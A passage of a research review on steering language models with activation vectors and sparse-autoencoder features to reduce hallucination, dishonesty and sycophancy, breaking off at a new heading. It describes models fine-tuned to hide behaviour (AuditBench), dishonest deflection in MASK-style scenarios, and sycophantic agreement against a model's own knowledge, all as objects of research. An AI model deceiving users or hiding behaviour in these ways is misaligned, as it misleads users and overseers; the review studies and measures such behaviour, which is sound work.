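The drop on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, is the largest reduction in made-up answers among these studies. However, the model also did worse on known TriviaQA questions, which is only partly visible in the table. Refusals and accuracy add up to more than 100% in most rows, so accuracy seems to cover only the questions the model attempted. If so, the share of all known TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from about 4% to 9%. The hallucination rate leaves out these new errors because it covers only unknown questions.

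Abstentions can also include factual claims that the scores don't reflect. When asked about the religion of a Father Jean Bernard, the trained model replied in one sample that it had no information about him, then gave details of a French priest called Jean-Bernard Vataud.

Three ordinary fine-tuning methods did nearly as well as CASAL, with hallucination rates of 33 to 35% on TriviaQA and 24 to 25% on PopQA. CASAL's advantage was mostly that it needed less training data. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, where they report that the hallucination rate fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the starting hallucination rate and accuracy printed for EntityQA are identical to those for the TriviaQA web questions, which looks like a copying error, so the true size of the fall is uncertain.

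The CASAL paper also compares CASAL with adding the contrastive vector during generation. Adding the vector cut hallucinations by a similar amount but greatly reduced accuracy on questions the model could already answer, from about 90% to about 10% when steering at layer 30. A well-chosen middle layer would do less damage. The paper is inconsistent about what replaced the correct answers. Its text describes more refusals when steering at later layers, while a figure caption puts refusals at a steady 10 to 15%. If the caption is right, most of the lost answers became errors.

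### Steering for honesty

Two recent studies used the MASK benchmark, so their target is honesty and not truth.

Herbster and colleagues put most of their effort into the contrastive data. In each of 50 training scenarios, the system prompt gives the model a job and describes a specific failure in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, so most confounds cancel. The model wrote its own reply to each version, and the researchers averaged the activations over that reply.

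The resulting direction raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from late 2024, from 53.6% to 81.2%. Simply adding the vector raised it to 77.1%. The version that reached 81.2% changes only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary, and moves those activations to a fixed point among the honest ones. However, at the strength chosen for honesty, a judge comparing answers to ordinary requests preferred this version to the unsteered model only about 9% of the time, where 50% would be parity. A gentler version that mirrors activations across the boundary scored 75.5% on MASK and won about 42% of those comparisons.

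*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* spreads steering over many layers, with a strength that follows a bell curve peaking at the middle layer. Its contrastive prompts instruct the model to act as if it were honest or dishonest. The direction at each layer is the first principal component of the paired differences, the axis along which they vary most. This direction is related to the mean difference but can differ from it, because standard principal component analysis subtracts the average first.

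*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* spread steering strength across layers in a bell curve, which raised honesty on the MASK benchmark in all seven models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. The bell curve beat steering at a single layer in every model except Mistral 7B, where the single layer reached 40.7% and the curve 32.9%. Single-layer steering lowered honesty in two of the Qwen models. Spreading the same total strength evenly over a block of layers reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 11.9%, well below its score without steering. The paper tuned its settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on the whole benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

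It is unclear how much of either improvement comes from evasion. In the scenarios that Herbster and colleagues wrote themselves, a reply that doesn't mention the error is scored as dishonest, so the model can't improve its score by keeping quiet. The MASK results are single honesty scores, which don't show how many lies became truthful statements and how many became non-committal replies.

### Do prompting and fine-tuning work better?

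Herbster and colleagues cite two evaluations with results unfavorable to steering. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty directly and found that steering reduced dishonesty by only about 15%, while fine-tuning did better. AXBENCH, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers general concepts. Herbster and colleagues report that their own steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by about 60%, and they attribute much of the difference to better contrastive data and a careful choice of layer.

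The best support for this reply comes from AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to hide some behaviour, which an AI investigator then tries to uncover. The investigator succeeded in 42 to 44% of cases without steering, 35 to 39% with an honesty vector supplied with the benchmark, and 83 to 91% with the new vector on the same models. Two vectors meant to represent the same concept can therefore differ greatly in quality. These two differed in more than their data, however, so the result doesn't show that the dataset alone made the difference. Computing both vectors at the same layer of the same model, and adding them in the same way, would test that.

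Fine-tuning doesn't always outperform steering. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* compares bell-curve steering with a fine-tuning method that trains on the same honest and dishonest contrast. Fine-tuning reached 28.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, about ten points below bell-curve steering, and it also came second on a Qwen model.

In the scenarios about admitting a failure, an honest instruction worked better than steering. Steering raised the honesty score from about 23 out of 100 under the dishonest instruction to between 62 and 77, while using the honest instruction instead gave about 93. An operator who controls the prompt would do better to change it. Steering is more useful when someone else has written the prompt or when fine-tuning has made the model dishonest.

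## Do sparse autoencoders contain features for truth, falsehood or not knowing, and do those features control answers?

Researchers with labelled statements can always compute a mean-difference direction for truth, but they can use an SAE feature for truth only if the SAE has learned one. Researchers have found single features that track whether a model recognises a name, and steering with them changes whether the model answers. There is much less evidence for a single feature that represents truth. When researchers changed features that predict errors, they corrected few answers and introduced at least as many new mistakes.

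### A truth score made of many features

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, wanted to detect when a model agrees with a user who is wrong, even though it would give the right answer if asked neutrally. To get the truth score they needed for this, they fitted a classifier over all the features in an existing SAE rather than picking out one feature for truth.

Their questions each came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They showed the model a claim that one of the two was correct and asked whether the claim was factually right. At the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, they recorded the activation of every SAE feature. They then trained a logistic regression to separate true claims from false ones, which gives each activation x the score

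s(x) = Σ_j w_j (a_j(x) − μ_j) / σ_j,

up to a constant. Here a_j(x) is the activation of feature j, and μ_j and σ_j are its mean and standard deviation over the training prompts. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights w_j pushes most of them to zero, so the score depends on relatively few features.

This is a linear probe that takes SAE features as input instead of the raw activation, and like any probe it needs a label for every example. It can score well even if no single feature represents truth in general. If truth is split over several features, as in the earlier example of geography, arithmetic and vocabulary, a classifier could separate true from false very well by adding them together.

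Shiromani and colleagues used the score only for detection. To steer with it, an operator would first have to turn it into a vector, for example by multiplying each feature's decoder direction by its classifier weight and adding the results. That vector might steer as weakly as other probe directions have.

In their main test, the user states the wrong answer and the model writes a short explanation, followed by a verdict on whether the user is correct. The Hypocrisy Gap is H = T − F. T is the truth score for the correct claim in the neutral prompt, and F is the truth score averaged over the tokens the model writes under pressure, with both standardised across examples. A large gap should indicate that the model agreed with the user against its own knowledge. These are the AUROCs for detecting such agreement, with a last column that reverses the sign of F:

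| Model | Gap (T − F) | T alone | F alone | −F alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.575 | 0.237 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.549 | 0.534 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.361 | 0.639 |

Shiromani and colleagues take the low values for F as a sign that the explanation score is a poor indicator. But an AUROC far below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above it, because reversing the score turns 0.237 into 0.763. Reversed, the explanation score does slightly better than the gap in two of the three models, so the neutral truth score added nothing in those two. F also averages over text that includes the verdict, so it may partly reflect an answer the model has already written. These results are better evidence that SAE features register agreement with a user than that they contain the model's view of what is true.

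The baseline was the model's own log-probability for each verdict, which scored between 0.42 and 0.50. The experiment didn't include a probe on the raw activations, so it can't show whether the SAE helped.

Shiromani and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on activations from the sycophancy test, and these reached only about 0.53. Existing SAEs that they fine-tuned on the test's data reached 0.964 for Gemma 7B and 0.943 for Mistral 7B. But the fine-tuning reshaped the features around this one contrast, and Shiromani and colleagues say the result is more like a specialised representation learner than a dictionary of readable concepts. The high scores are therefore not evidence that ordinary SAE training produces a truth feature.

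### How much does the learned dictionary contribute?

A classifier over SAE features may work even if the features are largely arbitrary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. One fixes the decoder directions to random vectors, another fixes the pattern of activations, and the third lets the decoder move only slightly from its random starting point. On sparse probing, where a classifier may use only a few features, the random versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72. The random versions scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.87 on feature interpretability, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs.

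One reason is that a large dictionary gives a researcher many features to choose from. Suppose someone has 200 labelled statements and 65,000 features that behave like independent noise. The feature that correlates best with the labels should reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. Testing on new statements would expose such a feature, but not one that tracks a real confound, such as a statement's topic or length.

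Other work also gives little reason to expect SAE features to have an advantage in detection. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) among studies that question when sparse features help with concepts researchers can already name. In AXBENCH, mean differences detected general concepts better than SAE features did.

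### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

The evidence is stronger for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 models complete facts about each one. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are approximate, because a model can guess a fact correctly about an unfamiliar name or get the chosen facts wrong about a familiar one.

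At the last token of each name, they recorded which SAE features were active. Each feature j then received a separation score:

s_j = (share of unknown names on which j is active) − (share of known names on which j is active).

A score of 1 would mean the feature was active on every unknown name and on no known one. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. Ferrando and colleagues then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest.

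The features that best separated known from unknown names and titles were in the middle layers, with the best separation around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. The top known feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top unknown feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Misspellings alone can't explain the unknown feature, because it was also active on an invented player named Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues then tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown features were active more often on these titles and the known features less often, as expected if they track familiarity.

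For steering, they switched to the chat version of the model, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. The SAEs had been trained on the base model, which lacked that training. They asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown names and added a feature's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set of common refusal phrases, such as a statement that the model had no access to the information.

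Adding the unknown direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question in all four categories. Adding the known direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but with the known direction added it made up an answer. These effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

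At the strengths used in this experiment, an added vector perpendicular to the activation accounts for about four-fifths of the squared length of the sum. A push that large could produce refusals by overwhelming the activation, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to decide whether to refuse. In a second, more informative experiment, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along the unknown direction. They did this by subtracting the component along that direction from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. Refusals fell sharply even though the edit added nothing to the activations, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it declines to answer.

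### How the unknown feature interferes with recall

The unknown feature may also affect whether the model can retrieve a fact. To trace how Gemma 2 retrieves facts, Ferrando and colleagues ran it on an unknown name, replaced individual activations with those from a run on a known name, and measured how far each replacement restored the prediction from the known run. Their results suggest that early attention heads combine the tokens of a name at its last token. Later heads then copy facts about the name from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

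These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction at the last token of a name reduced that attention, even for known names, and adding the known direction increased it. Strong steering with the unknown direction can therefore make the model less able to recall a fact it has learned. Steering with the known direction increases attention to the name, but the heads have no correct fact to copy if the model never learned anything about it.

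The features also had a small effect on the models' answers about their own knowledge. When asked whether they were sure they knew a given name, the models favored "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the unknown direction weakened this preference when the name was known, and steering with the known direction strengthened it slightly when the name was unknown.

### Why more refusals need not mean better refusals

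All 100 questions in the refusal test were about unknown names, so the desired result was for the model to refuse them all. But the same vector made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

Suppose a model declines to answer whenever an internal score for unfamiliarity is above 5.5. Five unknown names have scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and five known names have scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without steering, the model declines two questions, both about unknown names. Now an operator adds a vector that raises every score by the same amount:

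| Added to every score | Unknown names declined | Known names declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In this simplified model, adding a constant vector never changes how the names rank by score, so it is equivalent to lowering the threshold for refusal. It can make the model refuse more often, which may be worthwhile if errors are serious, but it can't make the model better at identifying which questions it can answer. Adding a mean-difference direction has the same limit. Clamping a feature would be worse if the score depended on that feature alone, since every name would then have the same score.

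Making the model better at telling known questions from unknown ones requires a change that depends on the question. An operator could add the vector only when a detector marks the name as unknown, or retrain a layer to separate the two kinds of question, as CASAL does. The detector's accuracy limits the first method, so the value of an SAE feature there would depend on whether it detects unknown names better than a probe or a mean-difference direction does.

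### A replication on a larger model

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, made that comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.859 for a mean-difference direction and 0.887 for a logistic-regression probe. As in the smaller Gemma model, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

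Vicentino describes the SAE feature as statistically indistinguishable from the other two and concludes that its advantage is interpretability, not accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.731 to 0.898 for the feature and 0.823 to 0.941 for the probe. But the intervals are wide, as is typical with only about 50 to 65 names in each group, so the feature could still be substantially worse than the probe, and there is no sign in the data that it is better.

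Steering with the single feature had no effect on refusal calibration, meaning how well the model's refusals match what it knows. This can be consistent with the near-total refusal in Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals on unknown names, and a vector that makes a model refuse more often, whether or not it knows the answer, could greatly raise that count without changing calibration. The models also differ greatly in size and training, and Ferrando and colleagues had already found a weaker effect in the larger models they tested.

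Vicentino then removed the contributions of 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations away from the effects of removing 200 random features, which looked like strong evidence of control. A Claude model then judged whether the answers about known names were correct:

| Answers about known names | Before | After removing 200 features |
|---|---|---|
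| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The model no longer gave any correct answers to questions about names it was supposed to know. The last row is the remainder. If it consists mostly of refusals, the model also became more willing to answer these questions, so someone who counted only refusals would think its calibration had improved. Vicentino concludes that the 200 features are part of a mechanism that induces hallucination and that they don't work for calibrating refusals.

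However, 8% correct before the edit is surprisingly low if the model really knew these names. The labels may not reflect what the model could recall, or the questions may have been unusually hard or the grading unusually strict. The percentages would also fit a sample of only 13 questions, with correct answers falling from one to none and incorrect answers rising from eight to ten, although they fit larger samples too. The drop from 8% to 0% is therefore weak evidence about how much knowledge the edit destroyed. The experiment is more useful as a warning about controls. Comparing an edit with random edits can show that the chosen features matter, but the answers must be checked to see whether the edit improved them.

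Ardoin, Cai and Wunder are more optimistic in *Where Confabulation Lives*. They used sparse projections to find directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities, and report that steering with these directions can change a model's behaviour with minimal disruption. But a steered model might invent fewer facts only because it refuses more questions in general, so the effect of steering on questions it can answer needs a separate test.

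### A feature that predicts wrong answers

A model can recognise a name and still get a fact about it wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that separate correct from incorrect answers among the questions a model attempts. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and read its activations just before the answer began. They ranked features by a t-statistic, the difference between a feature's average activation before correct and before incorrect answers, divided by the standard error of that difference. As before, they kept the feature with the best worst-case result across categories, but they omitted basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them.

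The chosen feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing or undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The feature may therefore represent something like uncertainty, and the model may have some information about a coming error before it starts to answer.

An operator could use this prediction to decide which questions the model should decline. For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose the model gets 50 of 100 questions right and the feature's values for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.732, declining the half with the higher predicted risk of error would remove about 33 of the 50 wrong answers and 17 of the 50 correct ones, so the error rate among the remaining answers would fall from 50% to about 33%. At an AUROC of 0.887, which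 the probe reached on the different task of separating known from unknown names, it would remove about 40 wrong answers and 10 correct ones.

These gains come from withholding answers, and they don't show that turning the feature down would correct wrong ones. An uncertainty feature may be active because a question is hard, and setting the feature to zero doesn't make the question easier. If the model never learned the fact, removing the signal of doubt could make it more confident in the same wrong answer.

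### An audit of prediction and control

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this step directly on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, including TruthfulQA, because a model's preference among fixed options is easy to measure. Before choosing, the model assigns each answer letter a score called a logit. The margin is

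m = (logit of the correct letter) − (logit of the strongest wrong letter),

so the model answers correctly when m is positive. An edit can change the margin without changing the answer, and the audit recorded both.

As in the other studies, the features predicted errors. Classifiers using up to 1,000 features at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. But a feature can predict errors for irrelevant reasons, for example because it is active whenever the correct answer is A and the model tends to avoid A. To detect such cases, Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented the questions in three formats and with the answers in different orders. They measured how much each feature depended on the correct letter, the format, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording of the text. They rejected features that ranked above the 80th percentile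 on any of these four measures.

With some further requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets, only 2,205 of 81,304 candidates survived. (The candidates exclude features read from the text of the correct answer, which an operator wouldn't be able to identify in practice.) The researchers took the 300 with the strongest evidence and then looked at what each feature would do to the answer. The direct effect of feature f on the margin is

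a_f d_f · (u_correct − u_wrong),

where a_f is its activation, d_f is its decoder direction, and u is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of a letter. This formula shows how prediction and control can separate. A feature predicts errors if a_f is higher before wrong answers. It moves the margin directly only if d_f has a component along the difference between the two letters' vectors. A feature can satisfy the first condition and have a dot product of zero in the second, although it could still act indirectly through later layers.

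This left 55 features for steering. The researchers edited one feature at a time on held-out questions where it was active, setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. These are the combined results for edits to the tokens of the question or the answer options:

| Edited features | Number of edits | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Average size of margin change |
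|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 0.187 |
| Random | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 0.146 |

The selected features had more influence than random ones, correcting 0.189% of the initially wrong answers against 0.058% for random features. The confidence interval for this difference excludes zero. But the selected features also made 36 correct answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones, so applying them left one fewer correct answer overall.

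The effects were also hard to predict. The average change in the margin grew with the steering strength, but it grew steadily in only 51.8% of feature-question pairs. The direction of the effect was unstable when the format or the order of the answers changed, even though the meaning stayed the same, so an edit that helps under one prompt format may hurt under another. The selected features moved the margin less than random ones did when the researchers edited them at the last token of the prompt.

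Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an existing SAE-based method for detecting hallucinations. Its features predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.775, but sets of randomly chosen active features reached 0.761, so most of the predictive power depended little on which features the method chose. About 95% of the method's features failed the artifact screen. Editing the method's features at the last token changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as editing the features that had passed the screen. On balance these changes favoured the wrong answer, and of 3,650 edits, 5 corrected a wrong answer and 9 made a right answer wrong. Neither predictive accuracy nor a large change in the margin was a good guide to whether editing the features would improve answers.

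The audit covers two small models, which answered 44% and 59% of the questions correctly, and it edits one feature at a time. Larger models may represent errors differently, and editing several features together could have a larger effect than editing any one alone. The multiple-choice questions also don't test abstention, where the features for unknown names had their clearest effect. Still, the correct answer was always among the options, so the model only had to switch to a different option, which should be easier than recalling a fact without any options.

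The gap between detection and control also appears outside SAE features. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) conclude that individual neurons in medical language models can be used to detect hallucinations but not to control them.

### Using a prediction without steering

A detector can reduce errors without a steering vector by triggering another response, such as a correction. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trains probes to locate factual claims in text written by a Gemma model and classify each as true or false, using training labels from Gemini 2.5 with web search. When a probe flags a claim, the model writes a correction or retraction there, and further probes judge whether the correction succeeded. Unlike a steering vector applied constantly, this method leaves unflagged text unchanged.

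A single SAE feature could serve as the detector in such a system, which would be attractive where labels are scarce or where an operator wants to inspect what triggered the correction. But finding the feature and checking that it tracks errors normally takes labelled examples. Going by Vicentino's figures, a probe or a mean difference trained with such labels would probably detect unfamiliar names at least as well.

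## Why did sparse autoencoders lose to simple baselines on AxBench, and does better feature selection change that?

Most of the experiments so far test a few features on one property. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, compares SAE features with mean-difference directions, probes, prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts. SAE features did worse than mean differences at both detecting concepts and steering towards them. Later work has raised the SAE scores considerably by choosing features more carefully. However, the two later studies that used AxBench copied the mean-difference score from the original paper instead of remeasuring it under their own conditions. Where researchers have run both methods on the same tasks, the better method has depended on the task.

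### How AxBench scores steering

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with short descriptions, most of them written by language models. The features belong to Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Examples include the Golden Gate Bridge and programming code with syntax errors. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four test sites: layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

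Methods that need labels received 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. Generating these examples cost less than one cent per concept, so using an SAE to avoid labels saves very little money on this benchmark.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept, half of them for tuning the strength, and steered it while it wrote up to 128 tokens. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appeared (c), whether the answer addressed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

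score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and it is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scoring, steered Gemma with a feature for China and asked it for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and it recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The ordinary average of those ratings is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. Steered with a feature for alcohol, the model correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then added a warning about excessive drinking. That answer got 2, 2 and 1, so its harmonic mean is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

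### What the benchmark found

The table shows averages over the four sites. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, adds a single vector as the other steering methods do, but trains it to make the model more likely to write the positive examples.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
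|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature, from its description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method outscored the described SAE feature, with ties counted as half. (The paper's text gives 61.6% for the mean difference and 88.0% for ReFT-r1, but the figures here match the averages of the four sites in its table.)

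The mean difference beat SAE features, but neither steered well. The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three of its ratings are 1. The mean difference averaged 0.239, so at most 24% of its answers scored above zero. That share was between 8% and 17% for SAE features and at least 45% for prompting.

Much of the mean difference's lead over SAEs came from the earlier layer in each model. It scored 0.297 against the SAEs' 0.177 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.322 against 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. At the later layers, the scores were 0.178 against 0.151 in the 2B model and 0.158 against 0.140 in the 9B model. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned 2B model with SAEs trained on its base version, but this mismatch can't explain the whole gap. The gap was about as large at layer 20 of the 9B model, where the SAE had been trained on the instruction-tuned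 version.

With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, steering past a certain strength also made the concept less prominent.

### Poor descriptions explain only part of it

AxBench takes every concept from the description of an SAE feature, which helps SAEs only if the description is accurate. Suppose Neuronpedia describes a feature as "legal disputes" when it responds to the word "against". Steering with it may work perfectly and still score zero, because the judge checks for legal disputes. The mean difference doesn't have this problem, because Wu and colleagues computed it from new text about legal disputes.

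The detection results suggest that such mistakes are common. The feature a concept was named after detected that concept with an AUROC of only 0.695, while another feature from the same dictionary, chosen using the labelled examples, usually reached about 0.92. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

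However, replacing the badly described features with better detectors didn't improve steering, and the average score went from 0.165 to 0.157. The probe was an even better detector but steered worse than either set of features. A classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914 on the detection test, so a feature could also do well by responding to a topic's vocabulary. Such a feature doesn't necessarily make the model write those words when it is used for steering.

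### Choosing features by what they make the model write

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call a feature an input feature if it mainly tracks what the model has read, and an output feature if it mainly changes what the model writes next. They tell the two apart using a list of 20 tokens for each feature. They get the list with the logit lens, which treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and shows which tokens it would favour.

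The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activation by ten times the largest SAE activation on that prompt. They then find whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, they compute

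P = (1 − r/V) p.

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 1%, so the output score is close to the probability that steering gives to the feature's most favoured token. Computing the score takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labelled data.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma, which was active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At moderate strengths it barely affected a sentence beginning "She saw a", and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 favoured the word "hair", and at a suitable strength it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

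Few features score high on both input and output. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer and found that features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third had higher output scores. Features in the middle layers had low scores on both. This matters for factuality because the features for familiar and unfamiliar names, and the most successful mean-difference directions, came from early-middle or middle layers, where selecting by output score yields few candidates.

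Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and ran AxBench on the 9B model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Mean difference, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

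The score in the bottom row is about three times the original SAE score and well above the mean difference. But Arad and colleagues' SAE scores were already higher than the original before filtering. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' result came without the filter, which added only 0.083. At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the gain, although raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.338.

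Something else in the set-up must therefore have improved SAE steering, possibly the intervention itself. Wu and colleagues added the decoder direction to the model's activation, whereas Arad and colleagues define a procedure that raises the feature's activation and passes the result through the decoder. Whatever the cause, the same change might also have helped the mean-difference method, which Arad and colleagues didn't rerun.

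The filter also seems to remove concepts from the average, since each AxBench concept belongs to one feature. If discarded concepts had been scored as zero, the average would have fallen rather than risen. The remaining concepts are probably easier ones with an obvious vocabulary, like hair, and prompting or a mean difference might also score higher on them. A fair test would compare all methods on these remaining concepts. Whatever the result, the filter doesn't help someone who needs a specific concept whose feature has a low output score.

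*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also selects features by their effect, but measures that effect by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. In all three models tested, features chosen this way steered better than those chosen by output score.

### Relabelling features with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the descriptions instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it, and predicted a given tag when that share passed a threshold. They then matched features to tags by how accurate the predictions were.

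Their accuracy measure is a version of the F1 score that penalises false alarms heavily:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN).

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts it flags. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their settings make w about 10. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". A feature that catches 60 of them and flags 5 others scores 0.57, while one that catches 90 and flags 100 others scores 0.15. Their ordinary F1 scores, with w = 1, are much closer, at 0.73 and 0.62. The penalty favours features that rarely activate outside the tagged topic.

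Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with at least 50 posts, required an output score of at least 0.001, and took the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping each feature. For several forums, the features scored about 0.6 on AxBench, roughly the same as LoRA in the original paper, but prompting still did better.

That score is about twice the 0.322 that Wu and colleagues report for the mean difference at layer 20, and nearly four times the 0.158 they report at layer 31. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues tested the mean difference on different concepts and at different layers. Jørgensen and Hansen reran only prompting and the SAE features with their original descriptions, and took every other baseline from AxBench. The new concepts also appear to be easier. Prompting scored higher on them too, which Jørgensen and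 Hansen attribute to simpler labels, and a mean difference might improve for the same reason. They could have checked this with the data they already had, by subtracting the average activation on posts without a given tag from the average on posts with it.

Some of the gain comes from the features themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen compared randomly chosen features with the ones their pipeline had selected, using the old Neuronpedia descriptions for both, and the selected features steered better. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference. This suggests that a feature that reliably tracks a topic in text often steers towards that topic too, at least in the layers tested, which tempers Arad and colleagues' conclusion. It also fits poorly with AxBench, where features chosen for detection steered no better. The difference may be due to the heavy penalty on false alarms,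 or to the pipeline keeping the best 50 matches across many possible tags, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose a separate steering strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did the same for each feature, although they present this as a departure from AxBench. They differed in using 20 instructions per feature instead of 10, which makes the choice less noisy.

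Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that the judge had scored too harshly. Steering with a feature labelled "training" filled an answer with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and a feature labelled "Spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both answers zero for the concept. Errors like these lower the scores of any method that makes the model express a concept indirectly. Their success may not extend far beyond Gemma, since they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs for that model.

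### One feature against a mean difference

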